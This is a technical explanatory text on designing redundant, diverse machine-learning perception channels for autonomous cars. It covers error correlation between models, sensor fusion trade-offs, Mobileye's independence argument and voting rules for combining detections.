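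The order is clearer at the ends than in the middle. The transformer's errors were less correlated with the ResNet-50's than SimCLR's were, and the comparison included only two models with a different objective and the same data. The larger changes also include smaller ones. ALIGN differs from the ResNet-50 in almost everything, so its low correlation is not due to data alone. Adding more data also does not necessarily make errors less correlated. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which contains the ordinary ImageNet, had a correlation of 0.65, no lower than that of the transformer trained on ImageNet alone.

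Even the ALIGN pair was far from independent, with both models failing on 12.7% of images rather than the expected 5.8%. ALIGN was wrong on 53% of the images that the ResNet-50 got wrong, while a second ResNet-50 was wrong on 82% of them. The differences between models followed a pattern that an engineer could use, with CLIP doing better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how people collected the training images.

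When the researchers fitted a classifier to ALIGN's features using ImageNet labels, ALIGN's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 84.7%, and its error correlation with the ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.49. Shared labels may have made the errors more alike, although the change in accuracy makes this uncertain. The share of images that both models got wrong still fell from 12.7% to 11.1%, so a developer who chose the version with the lower error correlation would have chosen the worse pair.

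A strong second model can have the same effect without adding much diversity. The most accurate model in the collection, at 90.2%, failed together with the ResNet-50 on only 8.1% of images. But the ResNet-50 was wrong on 83% of the images that the stronger model missed, and averaging the two gave 89.0% accuracy, worse than the stronger model alone. Weaker models can help if they are different enough. A version of CLIP with only 63.3% accuracy raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

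These comparisons do not vary the team or separate the effects of new data and a new objective. The small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate images had less correlated errors but were also less accurate. The closest evidence on teams is Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which students at two universities made the same mistakes.

### Rewarding disagreement during training

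Developers can also make diversity part of the training objective. The oldest well-known method is negative correlation learning, which dates from the 1990s and applies most simply to numerical estimates. Suppose network i produces the estimate fᵢ, the correct value is y, and f̄ is the average of all the networks' estimates. The loss for network i, which training tries to reduce, is

Lᵢ = (fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)².

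The first term penalises the network's own error. The second rewards its distance from the average output, f̄, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the reward. At λ = 0, the networks train separately. At λ = 1, the average of their losses equals the squared error of f̄, so training improves the accuracy of f̄ but not necessarily that of any individual network. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away and two networks estimate 10 and 30 metres, both losses are zero. This pair is useless as redundancy because each channel has to be able to do the task alone.

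For classification, a penalty can target shared errors directly. With two networks A and B that give class k the probabilities p_A(k) and p_B(k), one simple loss is

L = ½(ℓ_A + ℓ_B) + λ Σ p_A(k) p_B(k), summed over the wrong classes k,

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the usual losses. The sum works like the observed agreement in CAPA, but counts only wrong answers. If both give "billboard" a probability of 0.3 for a picture of a stop sign, that class adds 0.09 to the sum. If B moves its 0.3 to "speed limit", to which A gives no probability, the shared error disappears, although B is no more accurate.

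The trade is between individual accuracy and correlation. In this invented example, the joint failure rate comes from the formula for two equally reliable channels:

| Training | Each network wrong | Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Mild penalty | 6% | 0.3 | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Strong penalty | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% |

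The mild penalty reduces joint failures by about a fifth. The strong penalty gives the lowest correlation but also the most joint failures. It also triples the share of inputs on which one network is right and the other wrong, all of which the adjudicator must handle. When failures are rare and the correlation is much larger than the failure rate, halving the correlation reduces joint failures only if the failure rate less than doubles.

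*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) tested this trade-off on nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers, using four methods that reward or discourage differences between the networks' outputs. One measures diversity as the entropy (spread) of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks. Rewarding diversity improved ensembles of very small networks, such as ResNet-8, but consistently harmed ensembles of ResNet-18 and other large networks. Discouraging diversity did little harm to ensembles of large networks and sometimes improved them.

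Their explanation is that large networks are right and confident about most images, so on those images they can differ only by giving the correct class a lower probability. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. The loss of their average, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.01. If one network drops to 0.60 to increase diversity, the loss of the average rises to 0.23. A penalty only on shared wrong answers does less damage here, because two confident and correct networks share almost no error that it could remove.

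Abe and colleagues also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing architectures improved results slightly over repeating one, but using larger networks improved them much more, even though larger networks were less diverse. They judged ensembles by average performance, so their findings don't rule out that diversity reduces rare joint failures. Still, the findings place the burden of proof on anyone who gives up individual accuracy for diversity.

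The studies in this debate date from 2016–2023 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards. Nogueira and colleagues found something similar in more recent experiments with AI-written code, where no pair of models was more reliable than the best model alone.

### The Tsukuba experiments

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba have tested several kinds of diversity on the same images, so the effect of adding a second model can be compared with that of only changing the input. Machida used a small convolutional network as the reference. He compared it with a random forest, a support vector machine and two other neural networks, a dense one with no convolutional layers and an expanded one with an extra convolutional layer. He also gave the reference network altered copies of each image, which were shifted by two pixels, rotated by 20 degrees or had noise added.

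The test sets were the 10,000 handwritten digits described earlier and 2,520 photographs of 62 types of Belgian traffic sign. The reference network misclassified 109 digits and 130 signs. The table shows how many errors each alternative made and how many it shared with the reference network, calculated from Machida's coverage figures.

| Alternative | Digits: own errors | Digits: shared (of 109) | Signs: own errors | Signs: shared (of 130) |
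|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 373 | 114 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 294 | 93 |
| Dense network | 155 | 56 | 247 | 106 |
| Expanded network | 89 | 46 | 157 | 96 |
| Same network, shifted image | 393 | 70 | 605 | 109 |
| Same network, rotated image | 691 | 76 | 551 | 102 |
| Same network, noisy image | 128 | 93 | 142 | 127 |

The random forest and the support vector machine work on quite different principles from the reference network, but on digits they covered fewer of its errors than the other neural networks did, most likely because they were less accurate. Shifting the image covered about as many errors as adding a support vector machine and needed no training. On traffic signs, every alternative shared at least 70% of the reference network's errors.

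The overlaps also show how often a majority vote would fail, if any two errors on the same image count as a failed vote. A vote of the three neural networks would fail on 90 digits, compared with 89 for the expanded network alone. On signs, it would fail on 149, compared with 130 for the reference network. Replacing the two extra neural networks with the random forest and the support vector machine would raise the number of failures on signs to 230. Machida concludes that diverse models are more useful for detecting errors than for outvoting them. All three neural networks were wrong on only 29 digits, so a system that rejected every disagreement would miss at most 29 errors while rejecting about 2% of the images.

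Results for one class can differ from the average. The test set contained 45 stop signs. The reference network missed three and the expanded network missed four, while the dense network, the worst of the three overall, missed none. Altering the images did not help, since the reference network missed the same three signs in every version. The alterations also caused new errors, and the reference network classified only 29% of the stop signs correctly in all four versions. With 45 examples, however, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

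In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida tested whether a transformer combines well with convolutional networks. Each system had one transformer, either ViT or CaiT, and two convolutional networks chosen from BiT, ResNet and DenseNet. All five models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or its larger version. The tests used 10,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

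On CIFAR-10, the best combination, ViT with BiT and ResNet, reached 98.67% by majority vote. The paper presents this as an improvement, but ViT alone reached 98.69%. On CIFAR-100 the same combination reached 93.36%, compared with 91.75% for ViT, but it gave no answer on the 3.87% of images for which all three models disagreed. A second rule, which used ViT's answer whenever BiT and ResNet disagreed, answered every image and reached 91.65%. The two rules never give different answers to the same image, so the 93.36% can only be a share of the images that the vote answered. Counting all the images gives these results:

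| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT alone | 9,175 | 825 | 0 |
| Majority of ViT, BiT and ResNet | 8,975 | 638 | 387 |
| ViT decides when BiT and ResNet disagree | 9,165 | 835 | 0 |
| The same three plus DenseNet, by vote | 8,500 | 401 | 1,099 |

The vote replaced 187 wrong answers with no answer, and lost 200 right ones. That may be a good trade for a car that can slow down when it gets no answer. But ViT alone could also decline to classify the images it is least confident about, and Afrin and Machida do not compare the vote with that. Every combination they report also includes a transformer, so the experiment does not show how much the transformer's different design contributed.

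Combining models did help when none was far ahead of the others. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.08% when CaiT's prediction was used to settle disagreements between BiT and ResNet, compared with 97.71% for CaiT alone, the best of the three, and every image received an answer. Running all the models takes longer, however. ViT alone took 7.6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, and the vote with BiT and ResNet took 21.4. Running ViT only when BiT and ResNet disagreed reduced this to 13.0.

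### What to vary first

A developer with one trained model and almost no budget can start by running it on altered inputs, which requires no new training. The developer should record the failures that persist under every alteration and any new ones the alterations cause. Small shifts and rotations add no information about the scene, but views from different angles do, and Gottschalk and colleagues got much lower correlations with them.

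If the budget covers one more training run, the pretrained backbone is probably the best thing to change first. The second backbone should come from a different collection of images and a different training objective, as CLIP's does relative to an ordinary ImageNet network. Where a suitable backbone is publicly available, the developer only has to adapt it to the task, and usually gets a different architecture too. Five copies of one network trained with different seeds would require five training runs and five times the computation in the car, and one larger network might perform just as well.

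Data is the most expensive thing to vary and, for a perception channel, probably the most valuable. Splitting an existing dataset between two channels adds no labelling cost, but it leaves each channel with less training data, and both halves have the same gaps. A first step that is cheaper than collecting new data is to have a second supplier label a sample of the existing images, using its own instructions, to find where the labels are doubtful. Money for new data should then go first to conditions in which the existing channel fails. A diversity penalty can wait until after these changes, because it requires training the networks together, and updating one may mean retraining and remeasuring both.

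Differences between channels can also be nominal. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues built a three-version perception system for a simulated car from the small, medium and large editions of one object detector, YOLOv5. They tested it by randomly corrupting the weights of individual models, a fault that three editions can reasonably protect against. The editions offer much less protection against failing to detect a kind of pedestrian who is missing from the training data of all three.

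Reviewers should trace where each channel came from. Two detectors with different names may share a backbone, a label supplier or labelling instructions to ignore partly hidden people. Both may have been trained in a simulator whose pedestrians never crouch or fall. One channel may have been trained on labels that the other produced, in which case it has copied some of the other's mistakes.

The developer can also check diversity by retraining one channel with a new seed and using the failure records to count how many failures the two copies share. If a supposedly diverse channel of similar accuracy shares almost as many failures with the original, the differences between the channels reduce shared failures little more than a new seed does.

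## Using different sensors as separate channels

If glare erases a pedestrian from an image, neither of two networks reading it can recover the pedestrian, even if they process the image differently. A channel with another kind of sensor might still detect the pedestrian because it measures something else. This gives engineers a physical reason to expect the channels to fail in different encounters. That reason applies only to the sensors, though, and each channel also includes a network, its training data and other components.

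### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it. The image is detailed, but software has to infer how far away things are. A lidar supplies its own light, usually infrared, and measures distance and shape directly. A radar sends out radio waves about four millimetres long. The echo's delay gives an object's distance, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the car. Most car radars are much less precise than a camera or a lidar at locating objects sideways and vertically.

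| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare from a low sun | Part of the image turns white and can hide a person | Mostly works, though sunlight adds noise and can shorten its range | Works normally |
| Darkness | Little light arrives from beyond the headlights | Works normally because it supplies its own light | Works normally |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Droplets weaken the pulse both ways and can look like an obstacle | Loses little range because its waves are much longer than the droplets |
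| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens and in the air blur the image | Drops scatter the pulse, and a wet road reflects it away | Loses some range, usually less than lidar |
| Dark clothing | The person blends into a dark background | Fabric that absorbs infrared returns a weak pulse | Colour makes no difference, but a person reflects much less than a car |
| Stationary object | The network has to recognise it without help from its movement | Measures its shape whether or not it moves | Its echo resembles those of signs and bridges, and software may discard it |

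Lidar complements a camera well in glare and darkness. It helps less in fog or heavy rain, or when someone wears dark clothes at night, because both sensors depend on light. Radar copes better with bad weather, but it is the least suited of the three to finding a person standing still, partly because designers often use software to suppress stationary echoes. They do this to prevent needless braking, since a radar that cannot measure height well may confuse a sign above the road with a stopped car. Radars with finer resolution reduce the problem.

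The sensors therefore have different weak spots, but these overlap. Someone in dark clothes who stands still on a foggy night is hard for all three to detect. In the earlier example of two methods with different hard encounters, an overlap of more than one in a hundred made the pair worse than an independent pair.

### Early fusion, late fusion and separate channels

Engineers can combine sensors at several points in processing. In early fusion, one network receives the measurements from all the sensors, or features computed from them, and produces a single list of objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and another component merges the detectors' lists. With fully separate channels, each channel detects everything that matters for safety and can trigger the brakes by itself.

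Early fusion can be more accurate because it combines clues that are too weak to use alone. Suppose the odds that a shape beside the road is a pedestrian are 1 to 10. The camera sees a faint outline that is five times as likely if a person is there, and the lidar returns a few points that are also five times as likely. Either clue alone raises the odds to 5 to 10, a probability of 33%. Together they raise the odds to 25 to 10, or 71%, provided the clues are independent given whether a person is there. If the car reports a pedestrian when the probability is above 50%, a fused network detects this person, while two separate channels both miss them.

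Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines camera, lidar and radar. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, the company's Dmitri Dolgov calls the sensors complementary and says "they're not backups to each other". A safety argument for a design that fuses these sensors in one network has to rest mainly on the performance of the whole system. Engineers can switch off the lidar input and count the network's errors, but that only measures how the network copes with a missing sensor. They can't measure the failure rate of a separate camera channel because the normal system doesn't have one, and the network may use both sensors to detect almost every pedestrian.

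A fused network can also fail to learn all the useful information in its sensor data. Mobileye, which makes camera-based driver-assistance systems and is developing driverless cars, argues for separate training for this reason. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, present a made-up task with three sensors that each independently give misleading information with a small probability ε. The radar and lidar signals are easy to interpret, while the camera signal is a product of three inputs and takes longer to learn. Training the sensors separately and taking a majority vote gives an error proportional to ε². A single network trained on all three sensors stays at an error of about ε for 1/ε times as long as it takes to learn the camera signal alone.

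The delay makes sense because, once the network has learned to use radar and lidar, the camera matters only when those two disagree. They disagree on a fraction of about 2ε of the examples, so few examples train the network to use the camera. With ε at one in 1,000, the vote is wrong about three times in a million, while the fused network is still wrong 1,000 times in a million. The example shows that joint training can be slow, but not that fusion limits the accuracy the network can reach, since it could eventually learn the same vote. The example also assumes from the start that the sensors' errors are independent.

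Late fusion gives engineers separate detectors to test, but the merging rule determines whether they work as redundant channels. If the rule removes any pedestrian that only one detector reports, the car misses a pedestrian whenever either detector does. When each detector misses a pedestrian with probability p and the two seldom fail together, the car's probability of a miss is almost 2p, which is worse than using one detector alone. This is why Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation requires that each channel can trigger a detection without fusion or filtering.

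The second channel can do less than the first. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that checks the main perception system for dangerous errors in position and speed. The monitor needs a redundant sensor source to detect missed or non-existent objects. It compares the object list with an occupancy grid, a map of which areas around the car contain something. An obstacle in the grid can justify braking even if no detector recognises it. The simpler monitor detects only some kinds of error, so the safety claim must be limited to those.

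### Mobileye's argument for separate testing

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out the company's argument in detail. The paper is mainly about responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of mathematical rules for keeping safe distances and responding to danger. These rules work only if the car perceives the danger, so the paper also sets a target of at most one safety-critical perception error per billion hours of driving. Americans drive less than 300 hours a year on average, so testing the complete system directly would mean recording about 3.3 million cars for a year.

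The paper proposes three subsystems that rely on different technologies. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. There are two kinds of error, a miss (the subsystem treats a dangerous situation as safe) and a ghost (it treats a safe situation as dangerous). The argument assumes that, for each kind of error and each pair of subsystems A and B,

P(A and B both err) ≤ c × P(A errs) × P(B errs),

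where c is a constant. This is a limit on the ratio to independence described earlier, with c = 1 if the errors are independent. If no subsystem commits either kind of error with a probability above p in any hour, each pair shares a miss with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the majority misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, and adding the two gives

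P(the majority errs in either way) ≤ 6cp².

With c = 1, a subsystem can meet the target with one miss and one ghost per 77,000 hours. The paper concludes that about 10⁵ examples are enough to test each subsystem, instead of 10⁹ for the whole system. At the 95% confidence used earlier, each subsystem would need about 230,000 error-free hours, which is still far less testing than the whole system would need.

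The paper bases the assumption on how the sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, they should cause different errors. The camera would miss objects, and the lidar would report ghosts because particles in the air reflect its light. Since the calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not count as coincident.

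That last step is weak because fog also makes lidar miss things. Fog weakens the pulse on its way out and back, and a filter that removes reflections from droplets can also remove a pedestrian's faint reflection. The camera and the lidar could then miss the same person and outvote a radar that detects them. The paper does argue that an impaired sensor will report that driving fast would be dangerous, so the car will slow down and have more time to detect someone. This is a partial answer, but it works only if enough subsystems detect the poor conditions, and the paper offers it as a reason why ghosts would be harmless, not as evidence about misses.

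Later company documents describe two subsystems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built a development car that can drive with either one. Each subsystem must detect every element of the surroundings and build a complete model of them. Mobileye claims that each then needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensors first. It also claims that a fused system would need that much data again after every software update. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says the car can keep driving safely if one subsystem fails.

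According to an article on MacSurfer, Mobileye calculates that if each of its two subsystems has an error less than once every 30,000 hours, the pair would have one about once every billion hours, which is roughly the product of the two figures. The article calls the underlying assumptions questionable, starting with the assumption that the subsystems fail independently.

### What dependence does to the arithmetic

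The joint-failure formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Here p is one in 30,000 per hour for each subsystem, and the car fails only if both fail.

| Error correlation ρ | Average time between joint failures | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 million hours | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 225 million hours | 4 |
| 0.001 | 29 million hours | 31 |
| 0.01 | 3 million hours | About 300 |
| 0.1 | 300,000 hours | About 3,000 |

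Failures of quite different sensors can still have a correlation of 0.01. Suppose that each subsystem fails once in 30,000 hours, that one hour in 1,000 has dense fog, and that half of each subsystem's failures occur in those foggy hours. Each subsystem then fails in one foggy hour in 60. Even if the failures are independent within the fog, the subsystems fail together once in 3.6 million hours. The overall correlation is only 0.008, but the pair fails 250 times as often as Mobileye's multiplication of the two failure rates implies.

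The constant c in the 2017 paper makes this problem easy to miss because it looks like a fixed property of the sensors. For two equally reliable subsystems, c equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, so c rises if the subsystems improve while ρ stays the same. With ρ at 0.01 for every pair, each of the three subsystems would have to reach one miss and one ghost per 60 million hours to guarantee the billion-hour target. If failures were independent, one of each per 77,000 hours would be enough. For c to stay constant, the probability of joint failure has to fall in proportion to p², so engineers have to remove shared causes of failure at least as successfully as other causes.

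The units are also wrong, because multiplying 30,000 hours by 30,000 hours gives square hours. The calculation makes sense only if it multiplies probabilities of failure per hour, and it then counts the subsystems as failing together if they fail at any time in the same hour. If their failures were independent and lasted one second, counting by the second would increase the time between joint failures 3,600-fold, to about 3 trillion hours. If the failures lasted all day, the time between joint failures would be shorter than the hourly calculation gives. Counting failures per encounter with a pedestrian avoids this ambiguity, because both channels have to detect the same person in time.

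The argument is less fragile with a more modest target. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, report that Mobileye's target in its work with car makers is ten million hours between failures. If failures are independent, each of two subsystems can fail as often as once in about 3,200 hours and still meet the target. With ρ at 0.01, each can fail no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing this takes about 300,000 hours of testing per subsystem, a hundredth of the roughly 30 million needed to test the pair directly. This saving depends on knowing that ρ is no more than 0.01, and showing that from driving data takes about as long as testing the pair directly, for the reason given earlier.

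Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also explain why they do not want to rely on more training data alone. They imagine 1,000 rare situations, each of which causes one failure in a billion hours, so the system fails once in a million hours. Reducing this to once in ten million hours means fixing 900 of the situations. They estimate that this would take around three years, since a million cars driving an hour a day would at first encounter one situation per day. It would take more than six years, because the cars would encounter unfixed situations less often as engineers fixed more of them. A second channel could cover many of these situations at once if they cause failures only in the first channel's network, but it would not cover those that are hard for both channels.

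### Mobileye's current position

On its safety page, Mobileye still describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. It also puts "independence" in quotation marks and says only that separating the sensors increases it. Within each subsystem, the company adds different algorithms. For example, one detects vehicles from their appearance in a single camera's image and another by triangulating between several cameras, but both still depend on the same lens, light and weather.

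The product applies only if a detection by either subsystem is enough to make the car brake, which increases false alarms. Mobileye said at its 2025 presentation that unnecessary braking triples if any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes, according to the summary in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. The company's more recent design reduces false alarms by giving the three subsystems different roles. The primary subsystem proposes an answer, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks it. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer.

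Mobileye's braking example uses a camera as primary, a radar as guardian and a lidar as fallback. The car follows the camera and radar if they agree, and otherwise follows the lidar. The lidar must then agree with one of them, so the result is the same as a majority vote. The arrangement also works for lanes, where three different answers may leave no majority. It fails if the guardian approves a wrong proposal, or if the guardian rejects the proposal and the fallback is wrong. Both cases require at least two subsystems to fail. If each subsystem fails independently with probability ε, the probability of error is therefore at most about 3ε².

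In this design, if only one sensor detects a pedestrian, its detection is outvoted, so the car no longer has two channels that can each trigger braking. The roles also create another way for failures to be linked. The guardian must recognise wrong proposals, and it may well approve a plausible wrong lane more often than an absurd one. Its average error rate across all proposals therefore does not show how often it approves the primary's actual mistakes.

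Mobileye still combines different sensors. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that the company plans its own driverless taxi service with cameras, radar and lidar. Its leaders no longer base the safety case on failure rates alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long time between failures critical but insufficient, and add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk.

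### Measuring dependence between real sensors

The 2017 paper bases its assumption on the physics of the sensors. Neither Mobileye's safety page nor *True Redundancy* gives a count of encounters in which both subsystems failed. In 2022 Mobileye released a video of a car with both subsystems driving through Jerusalem at night. The video shows that the combination can work, but a single drive provides almost no evidence about rare joint failures. The artificial views that Gottschalk and colleagues tested do not provide that evidence either.

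Large collections of driving data may not help much either. Mobileye tests its perception software on billions of miles of recordings from customers' driver-assistance systems. These recordings can provide a lot of evidence about cameras. But according to the 2017 paper, only a few cars had lidar, and a recording without lidar data cannot show whether a lidar would have missed the same pedestrian as the camera.

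When both sensors are present, engineers still need to know about pedestrians whom neither detected. One way to estimate their number without labels is a method that biologists use to count animals, called capture–recapture. Suppose both channels detect 99,700 pedestrians, the camera alone detects 100 and the lidar alone detects another 100. If their failures are independent, the expected number whom both missed is

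(100 × 100)/99,700 ≈ 0.1.

But if fog had hidden another 100 pedestrians from both sensors, the three observed counts would be the same, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 1,000. The calculation assumes that the sensors miss pedestrians independently, so it cannot test whether they do.

A third sensor can reveal some of these joint failures. If radar detected 80 of the 100 hidden pedestrians, engineers could look for them in the recordings and confirm that both other channels had missed them. The remaining 20 might be people standing still, whom radar tends to miss. Engineers can check more reliably by staging encounters with dummies or volunteers whose positions they know without using the car's sensors. The tests should include combinations of conditions, such as dark clothing in fog. To convert the results into a joint failure rate for ordinary driving, engineers also need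 separate data on how common those combinations are.

### Causes that different sensors share

Some common causes lie outside the sensors, so a change of sensor does not remove them.

| Common cause | How it can defeat several channels | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A parked van hides a child from every sensor on the car | Drive slowly near hidden areas, and place sensors at different points |
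| Calibration | An error in the shared reference position shifts every detection the same way | Check each sensor against landmarks separately |
| Clock | A wrong time stamp puts moving objects in the wrong place | Monitor delays with an independent clock |
| Power | One electrical fault switches off every channel | Use separate supplies and wiring |
| Map | An outdated lane makes every channel misjudge who is in the car's path | Let current detections override the map |
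| Object taxonomy | No channel has a category for an unusual obstacle | Detect occupied space as well as known categories |
| Tracking | One tracker deletes brief detections from every sensor | Give each channel its own tracker |

At 50 metres, a calibration error of one degree shifts a pedestrian's measured position sideways by about 0.9 metres, which may be enough to place them on the pavement instead of in the road. If the error is in a shared reference, all the channels will give the same wrong position. At 54 kilometres an hour, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts the measured positions of stationary objects by 1.5 metres relative to the car. If the delay affects only one channel, the system may treat two detections of the same pedestrian as two people.

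A shared map can create a dependence between channels that a diagram of the sensors does not show. In the 2017 design, the camera subsystem uses a detailed map to convert positions in the flat image into positions on the road. If the radar–lidar subsystem uses the same map to decide which objects are in the car's lane, an error in the map can cause errors in both subsystems.

Shared labels are harder to notice because they take effect before the car is built. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe an automatic labelling system that can use an expensive lidar with a view in every direction. If this system misses people in dark clothing, a camera network trained on its labels learns to treat them as background. The car's lidar channel may have the same weakness for physical reasons. Testing against the same labels would also hide the problem. The labelling system has an important advantage over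 the car because it can use later frames. If a person becomes visible as the car gets closer, the system can label them in the earlier frames. Humans should still check a sample of the raw images, particularly where the camera and the lidar disagree.

An attacker can also make an object hard for several sensors to detect at once. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2021 security paper on this kind of attack.

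Separate perception systems provide redundancy only in perception. According to a commentary on Smartlab, Mobileye's two perception systems feed a single planner, and their errors are not entirely independent. If both systems detect a pedestrian but the planner wrongly predicts that the person will wait at the kerb, the car can still hit them. Mobileye deals with planning separately, through its rules for safe distances, so multiplying the two perception failure rates accounts for only part of the risk.

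## Combining the channels: voting, cross-checking and disagreement

The adjudicator combines the camera and lidar channels' outputs into a single decision to brake or carry on. Most designs use one of five rules.

| Rule | What the car does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel triggers | Brakes if at least one channel reports a pedestrian | Brakes for the false alarms of every channel |
| Majority | Follows the answer that more than half the channels give | Outvotes a channel that is right alone |
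| Unanimity with rejection | Acts on an answer only if all the channels give it, and otherwise reports that it has none | Often has no answer, and accepts any mistake that all the channels share |
| Averaging | Acts on the mean of the channels' probabilities or measurements | One bad output can shift the mean to a value that no channel supports |
| Primary with a checker | Follows one channel unless another rejects its output | The checker approves a bad output or rejects a good one |

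Averaging the channels' outputs can miss a pedestrian whom one channel has clearly detected. If the camera gives a 90% probability that somebody is in the road and the lidar gives 5%, the mean is 47.5%, and a car that brakes only above 50% does not brake. Similarly, if three channels place a pedestrian 10, 11 and 40 metres ahead, the mean is about 20 metres, twice the likely distance. The median (the middle value) is 11 metres, so it is a safer choice when one channel may be badly wrong.

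### Misses against false alarms

Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters and raises a false alarm in one of every 100 ten-second stretches of driving with nobody in the way. The car can brake if either channel reports a pedestrian, or only if both do. The table compares these rules when the channels fail independently and when the correlation between channels is 0.1 for both misses and false alarms.

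| | One channel | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per million encounters, independent | 1,000 | 1 | 1,999 |
| Misses per million encounters, ρ = 0.1 | 1,000 | 101 | 1,899 |
| False alarms per million empty stretches, independent | 10,000 | 19,900 | 100 |
| False alarms per million empty stretches, ρ = 0.1 | 10,000 | 18,910 | 1,090 |

In every row, the figures for "either" and "both" add up to twice the figure for one channel. If one rule produces fewer misses or false alarms than a single channel, the other produces more by the same amount. The only other sensible rule for two yes-or-no outputs is to follow one channel and ignore the other, so no rule lowers both kinds of error. Dependence makes the trade-off worse. With a correlation of 0.1, "either" allows 101 times as many misses as it would under independence, but its false alarms fall by only 5%.

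A third channel can lower both kinds of error. If failures are independent, a majority vote misses about three pedestrians per million encounters and raises 298 false alarms per million empty stretches. If every pair of channels has a correlation of 0.1, the vote misses 101 to 303 pedestrians per million encounters and raises 1,090 to 3,270 false alarms per million empty stretches. These figures are ranges because, as explained earlier, pairwise correlations alone don't determine the exact error rate of a majority of three.

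False braking is itself a hazard, because the driver behind may not stop in time. If the car passes through 100 empty stretches for every pedestrian it encounters, adding a second channel under the "either" rule causes about 1,000 extra false alarms for each miss it prevents. The ratio is the same with a correlation of 0.1, because dependence reduces the prevented misses and the extra false alarms by the same proportion. If more than about one in 1,000 of those false alarms led to an accident as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the second channel would do more harm than good.

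Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, include both kinds of failure in one estimate of risk. In simplified form, for a system that acts when either channel triggers,

risk per hour = c₁ × d × P + c_A × F_A + c_B × F_B,

where d is the number of dangerous situations per hour, P is the probability that both channels miss one, F_A and F_B are the channels' hourly rates of false alarms, and each c is the cost of the corresponding failure. Dangerous situations are rare, so d makes the first term small. Nothing similar reduces the other two terms, because a false alarm can happen at any time. The last term is a risk that the car would not have without the second channel.

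Designers who try to suppress false alarms can also suppress a true one. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and whichever was rated healthier was in control. That computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit also monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false warnings, since the fuel computers had better data. The investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger the warning.

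### Voting on detections

Comparing two labels for the same image is easy. Each object detector, however, produces a list of boxes, labels and distances, and the adjudicator must match the entries that describe the same object before comparing them.

In their simulated car, Wen and colleagues treated two detections as matching if they had the same label and their boxes had an intersection over union (the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover) above 0.8. Two boxes of equal size fall short of 0.8 if one is shifted sideways by more than a ninth of its width. For a distant pedestrian 18 pixels wide in the image, that is just over two pixels, so both detectors can find the pedestrian without their detections matching. A looser threshold prevents this, but it may match two different people standing close together.

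The outputs also have to describe the same moment. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres a second moves half a metre in a tenth of a second, which may be enough to prevent a match. Bloomfield and colleagues had trouble with timing when they simulated their golf cart. The simulator needed about a minute to produce 57 seconds of sensor data, and the delay accumulated during each test. They tried to align the lidar and object-detection data by time stamp, but this only partly solved the problem, and repeating a test could give different results.

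Partial agreement is harder to handle. If the camera channel reports a pedestrian and the lidar channel reports a bicycle in the same place, a rule that requires identical labels produces no detection, although both channels have detected something in the road. A majority vote on labels fails in the same way when three channels report a pedestrian, a bicycle and a road sign. It is safer to vote separately on whether anything occupies the car's path and on what it is, so that the car can brake for an obstacle whose type is in dispute.

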